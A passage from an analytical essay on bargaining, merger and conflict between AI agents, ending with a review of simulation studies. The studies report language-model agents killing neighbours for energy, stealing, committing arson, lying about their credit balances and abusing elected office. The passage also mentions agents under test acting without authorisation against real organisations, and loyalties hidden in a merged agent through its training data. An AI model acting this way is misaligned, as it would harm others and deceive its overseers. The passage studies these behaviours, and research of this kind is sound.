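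*Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race because mutual threats would slow both sides down. But it warns that well-funded projects may become very hard to hack or sabotage. Deterrence would then depend on missiles alone and would be dangerously unstable. A state would have to decide whether to start a war over a training run, and its rival might well doubt that it would go that far.

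The scheme looks weaker still between AI agents. An agent whose training run is sabotaged may lose only the work done since its last backup, so the saboteur would have to keep attacking. An agent with copies at many sites would also be harder to stop than a single national project. And sabotage is itself a form of conflict, so two agents that regularly sabotaged each other would not be at peace.

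### Slowing, sharing and binding

Slower improvement gives the rising side more time to make concessions to the declining side, but these may not persuade a patient agent to wait. Suppose again that war destroys a tenth of the prize, and that the rising agent hands over the whole prize every year until its chance of winning reaches 0.9. If the declining agent has an annual discount factor of 0.9, it will wait only if the rise takes at least eleven years. If its discount factor is 0.99, the rise must take at least 106 years, because an agent that patient cares mostly about what happens after the rise.

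Making an agent's rise smaller does more to prevent an attack than making it slower. In the two-period example, the declining agent will wait if its rival's chance of winning reaches only 0.4 tomorrow. Fearon notes that a rising state may do well to give up some of its new strength to avoid an attack. He interprets the European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too, as an example of this. AI agents could do the same while giving up much less, by sharing nonrival improvements such as better training methods, though an agent might hesitate to share a method that helps its rival find weaknesses in its systems.

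Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities. Two agents could cap each other in the same way, but they would need to check compliance. Counting chips is easier than detecting a better algorithm, but a cap on chips could leave much of the power shift untouched. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* warns that more openness could also backfire, if a country is alarmed by what it learns about its rival's progress.

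An agent might worry less about a rival's growth if it owned part of the rival. In the two-period example, a right to half of everything the rising agent takes tomorrow would be enough to prevent the attack, or a quarter if trade were worth 0.2 a day. Such a stake would even give the declining agent a reason to help its rival grow. But a dominant agent could cancel the stake as easily as it could break any other promise.

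Sharing improvements has an advantage over most other remedies because the rising agent can't take back what its rival has learned. Most of the others need something that still binds the rising agent after it becomes stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests building the restraint into the AI itself, so that it would refuse to help its own country subjugate others. For two AI agents, that would mean each had an unwillingness to exploit the other that the other could verify and neither could later remove.

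Otherwise the agents would need an enforcer that stays stronger than the rising agent, and they would have to set it up while both could still refuse. Chip makers could serve as the enforcer by threatening a boycott, but only until the rising agent made its own chips. The parties would need another arrangement before then, such as joint control of the new factory.

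## Does deep interdependence end in merger?

Two agents that jointly control a chip factory need fewer promises from each other about what it will supply. They could go further and hand everything they own to one agent that acts for both. Economic research suggests that close dependence pushes firms to merge, but that open trade lets countries stay separate.

### How an investment weakens the investor

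Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explain the pressure to combine with the example of a printing press. Its owner installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the press and $1,500 to run it. Once the press is in place, the best offer from anyone else is $3,500. The publisher can then claim that business is bad and cut the payment to just above $3,500, and the owner will still do best to accept. The owner can also allege a breakdown and ask for more money, because a newspaper with no other press available loses money every day it fails to appear.

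Economists call this the hold-up problem. Oliver Williamson had explained in *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975) that it arises because a buyer may have many possible suppliers before signing a contract but very few afterwards. If one firm owns both the newspaper and the press, nobody gains by threatening the other side. Klein and colleagues point out that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait and use a press anywhere in the country, generally don't.

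Hold-up can also prevent trade from starting. Suppose agent A could spend 60 on adapting its data centre to B's chips, which would create 100 of value that neither could get elsewhere. Together they would gain 40. But once A has spent the money, B can demand half of the 100, which would leave A with a loss of 10. A therefore doesn't invest, although a single owner of both businesses would.

A contract could fix the price in advance, and hostages could discourage threats. But no contract covers everything, and a threat to stop work during a lawsuit can succeed even when the contract is clear. Klein and colleagues assume that as investments become more specialised, the cost of contracting rises faster than the cost of common ownership. This may be less true of AI agents, which can quickly adapt software they built for one partner to suit another. The assumption is much more plausible for a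 power line that serves only one data centre.

### Why open trade favours small countries

In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore treat the size of a country as a compromise. A large country spreads the cost of its government over more taxpayers, but it also contains more people who disagree about what the government should do. *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration* (Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2000) adds trade to this account. A country needs a large population to have a large market if borders block trade, but with open trade even a small country can sell to the whole world.

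A later version of the model, in Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, gives the most efficient size as

S = √(4G/(h − 4(1 − ω)Y))

S is each country's share of the world's population, G is the fixed cost of a government, and h is the cost of disagreement. Y is income per person under fully open trade, and ω measures openness from 0 to 1. With Y = 1, G = 1/64 and h = 6.25, the best number of countries is six if borders stop all trade and ten if trade is completely open.

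The danger of war has the opposite effect. *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 2000) models people who meet in pairs, where a meeting between foreigners turns into a conflict with probability p. The country that spends more on defence then gets more of what is at stake. The number of countries is the whole number closest to √((g − pe)/2K), where K is the cost of a government, e is each person's stake and g measures how much people dislike a distant government. The table uses g = 4, e = 3.84 and K = 0.08.

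| Chance of conflict when foreigners meet | Number of countries | Share of all meetings that end in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 45% |
| 1 | 1 | 0% |

Countries combine as the danger of conflict grows, because people in a larger country meet fewer foreigners and each pay less for defence. The same reasoning suggests that AI agents with secure access to a market could stay separate, while agents that had to guard their own supplies would have more reason to unite.

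History supports only part of this account. The number of independent countries rose from 76 in 1946 to 193 in 2002, while trade expanded. But Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, note that trade also expanded during the nineteenth century, when the number of states fell from 125 in 1820 to 54 just before the First World War. They argue that cheaper transport at first made borders more costly, so states expanded to remove them, often through conquest. Later, they argue, it became worthwhile to pay for a second level of government, such as the European Union, which keeps markets open while its members remain small.

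If they are right, more trade among AI agents could lead to mergers or seizures unless the agents already had common rules to keep the market open, or at least adopted them early.

### What would it mean for two AI agents to merge?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, compared trading with merging in a mailing-list message, *trade or merge?* (2008). To merge, two AIs could build a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then transfer all their information and property to it. Or each could rewrite itself to pursue the combined goal.

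Two companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they lose some deals because one side knows more than the other. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company still has to supervise managers and workers who have their own interests. Wei Dai argued that if AIs merged by building a new AI to pursue a goal they had agreed on, it would need no such supervision. They would only have to check the new AI while building it, which he thought much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running. He concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one.

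His 2019 post *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* describes how one AI could also become very large without merging with another. Companies stop growing partly because coordinating people with different aims gets harder as they grow. A company run by copies of an AI that all served its chief executive would avoid most of that difficulty, so it could take over much more of the economy. The post suggests that a country might put all its productive resources under one such AI to outcompete others.

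Some of the savings don't depend on AI. Suppose one agent is the only supplier of a component, another is the only maker of the finished product, and customers buy 12 − P units at price P. If production costs nothing, the supplier charges 6 per component and the maker charges 9 per product. They sell 3 units and earn 27 between them. A merged agent would charge customers 6 instead of 9, sell 6 units and earn 36.

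A shared goal wouldn't remove every cost of size, however, since messages still take time to cross long distances.

### A weighted sum of two goals

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that says what a merged agent would have to maximise, under certain conditions. Both original agents and their replacement must choose consistently among gambles, ranking them by expected utility, and must agree on the probabilities. Whenever both originals are indifferent between two options, the replacement must be indifferent too. Its utility then has to be a weighted sum of theirs, apart from a constant:

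U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

If the replacement also favours any change that helps one agent without hurting the other, both weights can be positive. In the example below, a merged agent decides how to use a single site.

| Use of the site | Utility for A | Utility for B | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's project | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| B's project | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
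| Shared use | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

With equal weights, the merged agent shares the site between A and B. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it gives A the whole site, so a fifth of the weight does not guarantee B a fifth of the resources. If sharing were impossible, weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would give A the site every time. To protect itself against this, an agent would have to insist on a minimum share as well as a weight.

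### What happens when the agents disagree about the facts

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the AI researcher Andrew Critch dropped the assumption that both sides hold the same beliefs. In one example, a robot decides how to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green.

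If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If instead it gives Alice everything when it sees red and Bob everything when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but Critch proves that no robot with fixed weights can carry it out. To capture every such gain, the robot has to calculate each person's expected payoff from that person's own beliefs, and multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to what it observes. If the weights start out equal, seeing red changes them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob.

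This conflicts with a detail of Wei Dai's proposal, which averages the agents' beliefs separately from their goals. An agent built that way would assign red and green equal probability and split the cake, although both Alice and Bob would rather bet.

Small disagreements about probabilities can add up to a large shift in weight. If A assigns 60 per cent probability to what happens each day and B assigns it 50 per cent, A's weight relative to B's grows by a fifth daily. After 20 days, weights that started equal are about 0.97 and 0.03. B agreed to this because it expected to win, and it may no longer exist to object when it loses.

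The result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. AI agents that had shared their evidence might have little left to bet on. But if only one agent has important evidence, Critch suggests that the other might give up some weight in exchange for it.

### Agreement or surrender?

Neither theorem determines the starting weights. Critch notes that a policy can be Pareto optimal even if it serves one party and ignores the other, though nobody would expect the ignored party to agree to it. In practice, the weights depend on what each agent would get without a deal.

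Suppose A and B can each produce 10 alone, or 22 in total if they merge, and they split equally whatever the merger adds to what they would have without it. If both can safely walk away, the merger adds 2 and each gets 11. Now suppose A could attack and would expect to end up with 12 while B lost everything. The merger then adds 10 to their combined 12, so A gets 17 and B gets 5. B agrees because 5 is better than nothing, but it would have had 10 if A had left it alone. An outsider would see a voluntary merger that raised total output from 20 to 22.

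If each agent's utility is the square root of the resources that go to its goals, the merged agent splits the resources 11 and 11 with equal weights, and 17 and 5 with weights of about 0.65 and 0.35. The merged agent's goals therefore still reflect the threat long after A has given up its weapons.

England's union with Scotland in 1707 involved both agreement and threat. In 1705 the English parliament threatened to bar Scotland's linen, cattle and coal, which made up a large part of its exports, unless the Scots negotiated. It repealed the threat before the ban took effect. Under the union, Scotland gained free access to English and colonial markets and a large payment. Scotland had about a sixth of the combined population but got only 45 of the 558 seats in the House of Commons. England could use trade as leverage partly because the trade was valuable to Scotland.

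An agent that expects to merge has a reason to make itself look more dangerous beforehand. In the example, if A convinced B that an attack would bring A 14 instead of 12, A would get 18 from the merger. Critch lists this incentive to exaggerate among the unsolved problems of negotiating over a shared machine. B may doubt the claim, so the two could end up fighting over the terms of a merger that both wanted.

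Merger has one advantage for an agent in decline, because if the merged agent's weights are fixed, no rising rival remains to break its promises later. In the earlier two-period example, both agents would do better by merging than by fighting if the merged agent devoted 1.6 to the declining agent's goals and 0.4 to the rising one's. They would have to merge while the declining agent was still strong, since later it could demand much less.

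### Can each side trust the new agent?

Wei Dai's argument depends heavily on the original agents being able to check their replacement. That would be fairly easy if the replacement's goal were a few lines of readable code, but nobody can yet reliably read the goals of a trained model. One side could have used the training data to give the replacement a hidden loyalty to that side, which would appear only after the handover. Engineers can already combine some models by averaging their weights, but they can't use this method to set how much each model's goals count.

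An agent can also misstate its goals. With equal weights, A could claim that sharing the site in the earlier table is worth only 2 to it and that B's project would harm it by 10. The merged agent would then choose A's project, and A would get 10 instead of the 7 it would have got by being honest. B might catch the lie by studying A's past choices, unless A had prepared for this.

Merger requires much more trust than trade, because an agent cheated in a merger has already handed over everything, while a trader may lose only one shipment. Suppose B would get 11 from an honest merger, nothing from a rigged one and 10 by staying separate. B should then refuse if the chance of rigging is above about 9 per cent. But if A will otherwise attack and leave B with nothing, B should accept the offer of 5, however likely A is to have rigged the deal. So an agent under threat may skip the checks that would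 make merger safe.

The agents could transfer their property in small steps and stop if something looked wrong. This would limit early losses, but a disloyal replacement might behave well until it controlled enough to win a fight.

Mergers may also stop before only one agent remains. Agents that rewrite themselves might need a trusted third party to confirm that each has kept its word, and Wei Dai pointed out that the last two would have no third party left. Another of his posts, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, notes that an AI whose human overseers can correct it or shut it down may be unable to merge with one that has no such overseers, or different ones. An agent working for a company would also need its owners' consent to give away their property.

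### Does union bring peace?

The political scientist Karl Deutsch and seven colleagues studied this question for states in *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957). They called a group a "security community" if its members can be confident that they will not fight each other. In an amalgamated security community, such as the United States in the twentieth century, the members share a government. In a pluralistic one, such as the United States and Canada, they keep separate governments. Deutsch and his colleagues found that pluralistic communities were somewhat easier to establish and preserve.

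Norway and Sweden shared a king from 1814 to 1905. They quarreled repeatedly during the union, which ended with troops near the border, but they have not come close to war since. Separation worked partly because neither country wanted to conquer the other, so this case is weaker evidence about agents that want to conquer each other.

Regions that share a government and trade closely can still go to war. New England's mills ran on cotton from the American South, and northern merchants and banks handled much of the South's business, but the civil war that began in 1861 killed at least 600,000 people. Many southern leaders expected Britain to side with them because it needed their cotton, which made it easier to contemplate breaking with the North. Yugoslavia's republics shared a currency and a market when they went to war in 1991. After the union of 1707, major risings broke out in Scotland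 in 1715 and 1745, driven both by opposition to the union and by hope of restoring the Stuart kings.

Alesina and Spolaore assume that people in the same country never fight, so their model can't explain such wars. The single country in the last row of their table is peaceful by assumption. Klein and colleagues are more cautious about firms. They note that common ownership doesn't remove every contracting problem and that similar disputes continue inside a company.

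States and companies remain divided after a merger because their members keep their own aims. Two AI agents that replaced their goals with a combined one would leave no faction to rebel. If they only appointed a joint manager and kept their own goals, they would be more like a state, and each might fight to control the manager. Copies of the merged agent could still diverge if they learned from different experience or followed different instructions, and a hidden loyalty could turn some copies against the rest.

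### One agent or many?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, such as an AI or a world government. He has argued that a singleton could prevent wars and arms races that separate powers can't stop by themselves. It would also have no partner that could exploit its dependence and no rival about to overtake it. If separate agents had a 1 per cent chance of a ruinous war each year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 63 per cent, which explains why some people would accept considerable risks to end the competition.

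The case for a singleton depends on its goals, as Bostrom recognises. If one of many agents has bad goals or makes a serious mistake, others may notice, refuse to deal with it or defend its victims. A singleton has no peers to do this. It might keep internal critics, but it would decide whether to listen to them. In Thompson's model, a strong AI also takes less from weaker parties when they can move to a rival's territory, and under a singleton they would lose that option.

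A partial merger can be worse for outsiders than no merger or a complete one. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AIs able to combine their goals would no longer need law to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi's reason for strong agents to respect everyone's property, that each fears being robbed next, would then no longer apply to them. An agent left out of the merger would face one stronger neighbour instead of several that had to watch each other.

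Separate agents can usually merge later if trade and common rules turn out to be too weak, but a merged agent could split only if it chose to, and splitting would seldom serve its combined goal. This favours waiting to merge, unless one of the agents is growing so fast that the others will soon have nothing to bargain with.

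## What have AI agents done when they could trade or take?

Researchers have built small simulated worlds in which AI agents can give, exchange, rob or kill. None of these experiments varied the value of trade while holding everything else fixed, so none directly tests whether trade restrains conflict. But they show what some agents do when the simulation allows them to take from others.

### Attacks when there was nothing to trade

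Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather food. Each step, an agent loses 1 unit of energy if it stands still and 2 if it moves, and it dies when it runs out. It can collect energy, give some to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions don't mention any penalty for attacking or any chance that an attack will fail. They also give the agents no goal, not even survival.

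In the harshest test, two agents with 20 units of energy each stood side by side in a world with no other energy. The table shows the proportion of trials in which each model attacked or shared. For the last two columns, the instructions included one extra sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked (game) | Shared (game) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
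| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One agent told its victim, "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings." But five of the eight models never attacked, even though they were about to run out of energy. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but the results for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 don't fit that conclusion well.

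The paper doesn't report the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 8 per cent of the time if the sentence made no difference.

These agents had no trade to lose. Killing also wasted no energy under the rules. Two agents standing still would live about 20 steps each, while a killer would live about 40, so the total was the same. By the definition used so far, the killing was seizure, not conflict. The test shows that some models will kill for a small gain when their victim has nothing to offer them, a situation where the commercial peace predicts no restraint.

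In longer runs, where energy grew back and up to 60 agents lived together for 1,000 steps, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. The only other agents that attacked were Gemini 2.5 Flash agents.

### Exchange when there was nothing to steal

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, August 2026) described worlds where agents could send each other energy, lend it and make promises, but could not steal or attack. Each world had six agents, all running on either GPT or DeepSeek models, and lasted up to 25 days. Every agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day, plus 0.08 each time it called its model. The agents could earn energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles. There were three a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units.

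In a preliminary world without puzzles, the agents exchanged 83 messages and chose leaders but never sent each other any energy. In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, which had puzzles, the agents made 86 transfers totalling 135 units, about 14 per cent of what they had earned. Thirty-two of the transfers let an agent meet a daily charge that it otherwise could not have met. Two of the 12 worlds had no transfers, although their agents had the same tools.

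Four other worlds still displayed energy balances, but running out of energy had no effect. Agents in these worlds made one transfer in total, compared with 41 in matched worlds where energy mattered. They still competed for the puzzles, making 36 promises of access to them and five deals that traded a vote for work.

The closest the agents came to taking was misusing elected office. In six of the 12 main worlds, an elected leader decided who got the puzzles, while in the other six the system assigned them at random. Leaders with this power gave themselves more puzzles than leaders received under random assignment, and inequality rose. One election winner later told a supporter that it had broken its promise to them.

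The study suggests that agents begin to exchange when they have something scarce to produce and suffer if they run out. All six agents in a world started out identical, and many transfers were emergency help or loans rather than payment for something the buyer couldn't make, so the study doesn't show deep interdependence. Even with exchange, the average agent in the main worlds lasted only 11 of the 25 days.

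### A town where agents could do both

The company Emergence AI built a simulated town in which agents could pay each other, but could also steal, punch each other and burn down buildings. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports on five versions of the town, each run for 15 days with ten agents. Four versions each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy, and died if it reached zero. They started with three credits and could earn more when other agents voted to reward their work. The rules banned theft and violence but set no fixed penalty. An agent that stole risked damaging its relationships, being reported to the police, and being punished or even deleted by a vote.

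| Town | Agents alive at the end | Credits given or paid per agent per day | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0.81 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 1.40 | Extreme |
| Mixed | 3 | 4.44 | Medium |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Not calculated | Extreme |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Not calculated | Low |

The towns had the same rules, so the differences probably come mostly from the models. Of the three towns that survived, the most peaceful had the least exchange, the opposite of what commercial peace theory predicts. But three towns are far too few to establish a pattern, and the transfers include gifts, so they don't measure what the agents would have lost if trade had stopped.

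The counts for the mixed town add up to 237 offences, apparently 158 punches, 55 arsons and 24 thefts. Only the thefts brought the offender any credits, so most of the violence wasn't robbery. The agents' instructions described violence as criminal but also listed punching as a way to gain influence, one of the needs the agents had to maintain. Some agents may have punched others for that reason.

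Two agents running on Gemini committed 216 of the 237 offences. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town but only 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours restrained them. The rate in the Grok town could also have been higher because the agents there kept retaliating against each other until all ten had died, which took less than four days. Akkil and colleagues repeated each version several times and found broadly similar outcomes, but the detailed figures come from one run of each.

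The Claude town had no recorded crime but the most verified deception. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits, claiming to have none left when its account still had some. An agent that refuses to steal may still take by lying, which a count of attacks would miss.

### Selfish agents among hunters

In *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), agents gained from working together rather than from exchange. Eight agents, all running on GPT-5-mini, played prehistoric hunter-gatherers. They could gather plants alone, but hunting large animals was safer and more successful in a group. They could also share food, rob or fight. Robbery reduced the robber's health slightly more than other actions did, and a stronger robber was more likely to succeed. The victim could choose whether to retaliate.

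The instructions gave each agent one of four characters. For each character, the table shows how many of the 20 runs ended with at least one such agent alive after 80 steps.

| Character | Runs survived, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Helps everyone | 12 |
| Helps those who help others | 10 |
| Helps only its family | 8 |
| Selfish | 4 |

When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes killed each other, reasoning that another selfish agent would only compete with them and never help. Agents that cared only about their families also attacked selfish ones first. So a reputation for taking could be dangerous even without courts or police.

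Zhou and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that cooperation drives survival. However, they also defined selfish agents as ones that don't feed their children. Children start with very little health and inherit their parent's character, so many selfish families may have died out from neglect even where robbery benefited the robbers. The results also can't show whether gains from hunting together make an agent less willing to rob, because each agent's character was fixed.

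### Earlier experiments with barter and robbery

In 2022 Michael Johanson and colleagues at DeepMind trained simpler agents by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards an agent for good outcomes and lets it learn how to reach them. The agents produced and ate two kinds of fruit. They learned to barter, and their prices responded to supply and demand much as economists would predict. Some learned to buy fruit where it was cheap and carry it to where it was expensive. The software exchanged fruit only when two offers matched, so agents couldn't take fruit from each other.

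*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) added robbery to the agents' options. Nine agents running on GPT-3.5 each started with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Each day an agent could farm, offer a trade, give something away or try to rob another agent. A robber gave up farming that day. If the victim resisted, the stronger agent was only somewhat more likely to win. With typical strengths of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, it won 60 per cent of the time. A victim could instead submit permanently, letting the robber take what it wanted in return for protection from others.

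The agents often robbed each other at first, but in all four baseline runs they all ended up under one ruler. Dai and colleagues report that the agents then became more peaceful, and compare this to Thomas Hobbes's theory that people accept a sovereign to escape a war of all against all.

Much of this peace came from the rules. Submission was permanent, and an agent that submitted brought its own subordinates with it, so groups could merge but never split. The instructions also gave agents a level of aggressiveness and a desire for glory. The agents had little reason to trade, since they all started with the same land. Farming brought in an average of 5 units of food a day and covered a day's needs nine times out of ten, so they weren't robbing each other to survive. The ruler could still take from its subjects, who were not allowed to resist. This peace is closer to Thompson's model of an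 AI that limits its taking than to a commercial peace.

In later experiments, language-model agents have not generally followed this path. The Claude agents in Emergence World had no ruler and no initial period of violence, and they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals. The Grok agents fought from early on but died out without establishing an authority. The foraging agents' hostility depended largely on the characters they had been given. These newer results suggest that GPT-3.5's early robberies reflected that model and its instructions more than a general tendency of AI agents.

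### Why peaceful markets don't settle the question

Other trials have come closer to real commerce. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025), agents acting for customers often accepted the first offer they received from agents acting for businesses. In a 2026 trial at Anthropic, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for the company's staff. Such trials can show whether agents bargain well or treat weaker agents unfairly.

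These market experiments can't test whether trade prevents conflict, because the agents had no way to take anything by force. An agent that never steals in such a market may be restrained by the prospect of future deals, by its training, or only by having no way to steal. The training experiments in "Moloch's Bargain" had the same limitation, while Payne's crisis simulations allowed force but gave the rivals nothing to trade. Many market experiments are also very small. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that studies of competing agents often use only two agents and a fixed set of moves. Some of those agents divided the market between them without being told to, so peace between sellers can also harm their customers.

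In 2026, AI agents under test took unauthorised action against real outside organisations. These incidents are better evidence than a game that some agents are willing to take things without permission. But the organisations were not rival agents that could trade with the attackers or fight back, so the incidents are weak evidence about when two agents would choose conflict over a deal.

### How far can we trust these results?

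A language model may treat a survival simulation as a story to continue. Its training data includes many accounts of desperate people fighting over food, and perhaps Hobbes and descriptions of Sugarscape. *The Energy Society* (2026), which describes another survival simulation, explains that models can imitate people because they are trained on so much human behaviour. This makes them useful for studying societies, but an attack may then show what the model predicts a character would do.

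The same doubt applies to peaceful behaviour. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) analysed 27,269 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found nearly 100,000 mentions of economic matters. It leaves open whether agents that seem to share beliefs are coordinating or repeating patterns from their training. Zhang and Shang handled this problem better than most by counting a loan only when the records showed that energy had moved both ways. A simple search of the messages had found 169 apparent promises, but many were requests or hypothetical remarks.

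Prompt wording seems to matter only in some settings. One extra sentence may have stopped most of GPT-4o's attacks, but it made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Zhang and Shang removed the instruction to survive from four worlds, emergency transfers hardly changed. Wording may affect a model's choice between attacking and dying more than its everyday exchanges, though no study has compared the two directly.

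The samples are also smaller than they look. Ten copies of one model share the same training, so ten thefts in one town are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Zhang and Shang rightly treat each world as one observation, so their main comparison has 12. Most of the models were cheap or are now out of date. Hammond and colleagues have called for studies of how well simulations predict what agents do once deployed. Until researchers do that work, these rates of theft and attack are poor estimates of what deployed agents would do.

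The differences between models are harder to dismiss because they appeared under identical rules and wording. They suggest that an agent's training can matter more than its circumstances, at least when the stakes are as small as in these worlds.

### An experiment that could test the claim

A proper test would change one condition at a time. Suppose two agents each produce 10 points a round, and trade adds either 2 or 8 points for each. Either agent can attack the other by giving up either 5 or 80 points. An attack succeeds half the time, and the attacker then gets the other agent's 10 points in that round and every later one. If the attack fails, both agents keep their own production. Trade stops whether or not the attack succeeds.

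In half the games, an agent that loses its partner can replace the lost gains itself from the next round on, while in the rest it never can. Each game has a fixed chance of ending after every round, which makes the last round unpredictable. This chance is set so that games last either 4 or 20 rounds on average.

These choices give 16 combinations. The table shows how many points an agent can expect to gain by attacking in the first round, compared with trading to the end, if its partner would never attack.

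| Gain from trade | Can replace partner | Attack costs 5, 4 rounds | Attack costs 5, 20 rounds | Attack costs 80, 4 rounds | Attack costs 80, 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 7 | 55 | −68 | −20 |
| 2 | Yes | 13 | 93 | −62 | 18 |
| 8 | No | −17 | −65 | −92 | −140 |
| 8 | Yes | 7 | 87 | −68 | 12 |

In the first cell, for example, an attacker expects to gain 20 points from captured production, but it loses 8 points of trade and uses 5 on the attack. Raising the gain from trade from 2 to 8 makes even an attack that uses few points unprofitable if the attacker can't replace its trading partner, but hardly matters if it can.

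A longer relationship makes an attack more tempting in the rows where trade is worth little, and less tempting in those where trade is valuable and the partner is irreplaceable. A model whose choices depend on what it would lose by attacking should produce this pattern, while one that simply avoids violence or always attacks the weak would not.

The experimenters would need many more games than earlier studies ran. They would need about 90 games in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between attack rates of 30 and 50 per cent. Running 100 games per combination would take 1,600 games for each pair of models. Some pairs should be copies of one model and others should be models from different developers, since copies may trust each other more or simply make the same choice.

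The experimenters should also describe the same payoffs in several ways: as a dispute between firms, a fight for survival, and a choice between unnamed options. If attack rates vary more with the description than with the payoffs, the experiment has mainly measured role-play. Agents should be able to exchange their points for something they need for an assigned task, such as computing time, because transfers almost disappeared in Zhang and Shang's worlds when energy had no consequences.

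In a second version, agents could demand points instead of attacking. Threats would probably replace some attacks, and the weaker agent would often hand over the points. The experimenters would then have to record both how often the agents fought and how they divided the points, since trade might reduce the fighting while leaving one agent with almost nothing.
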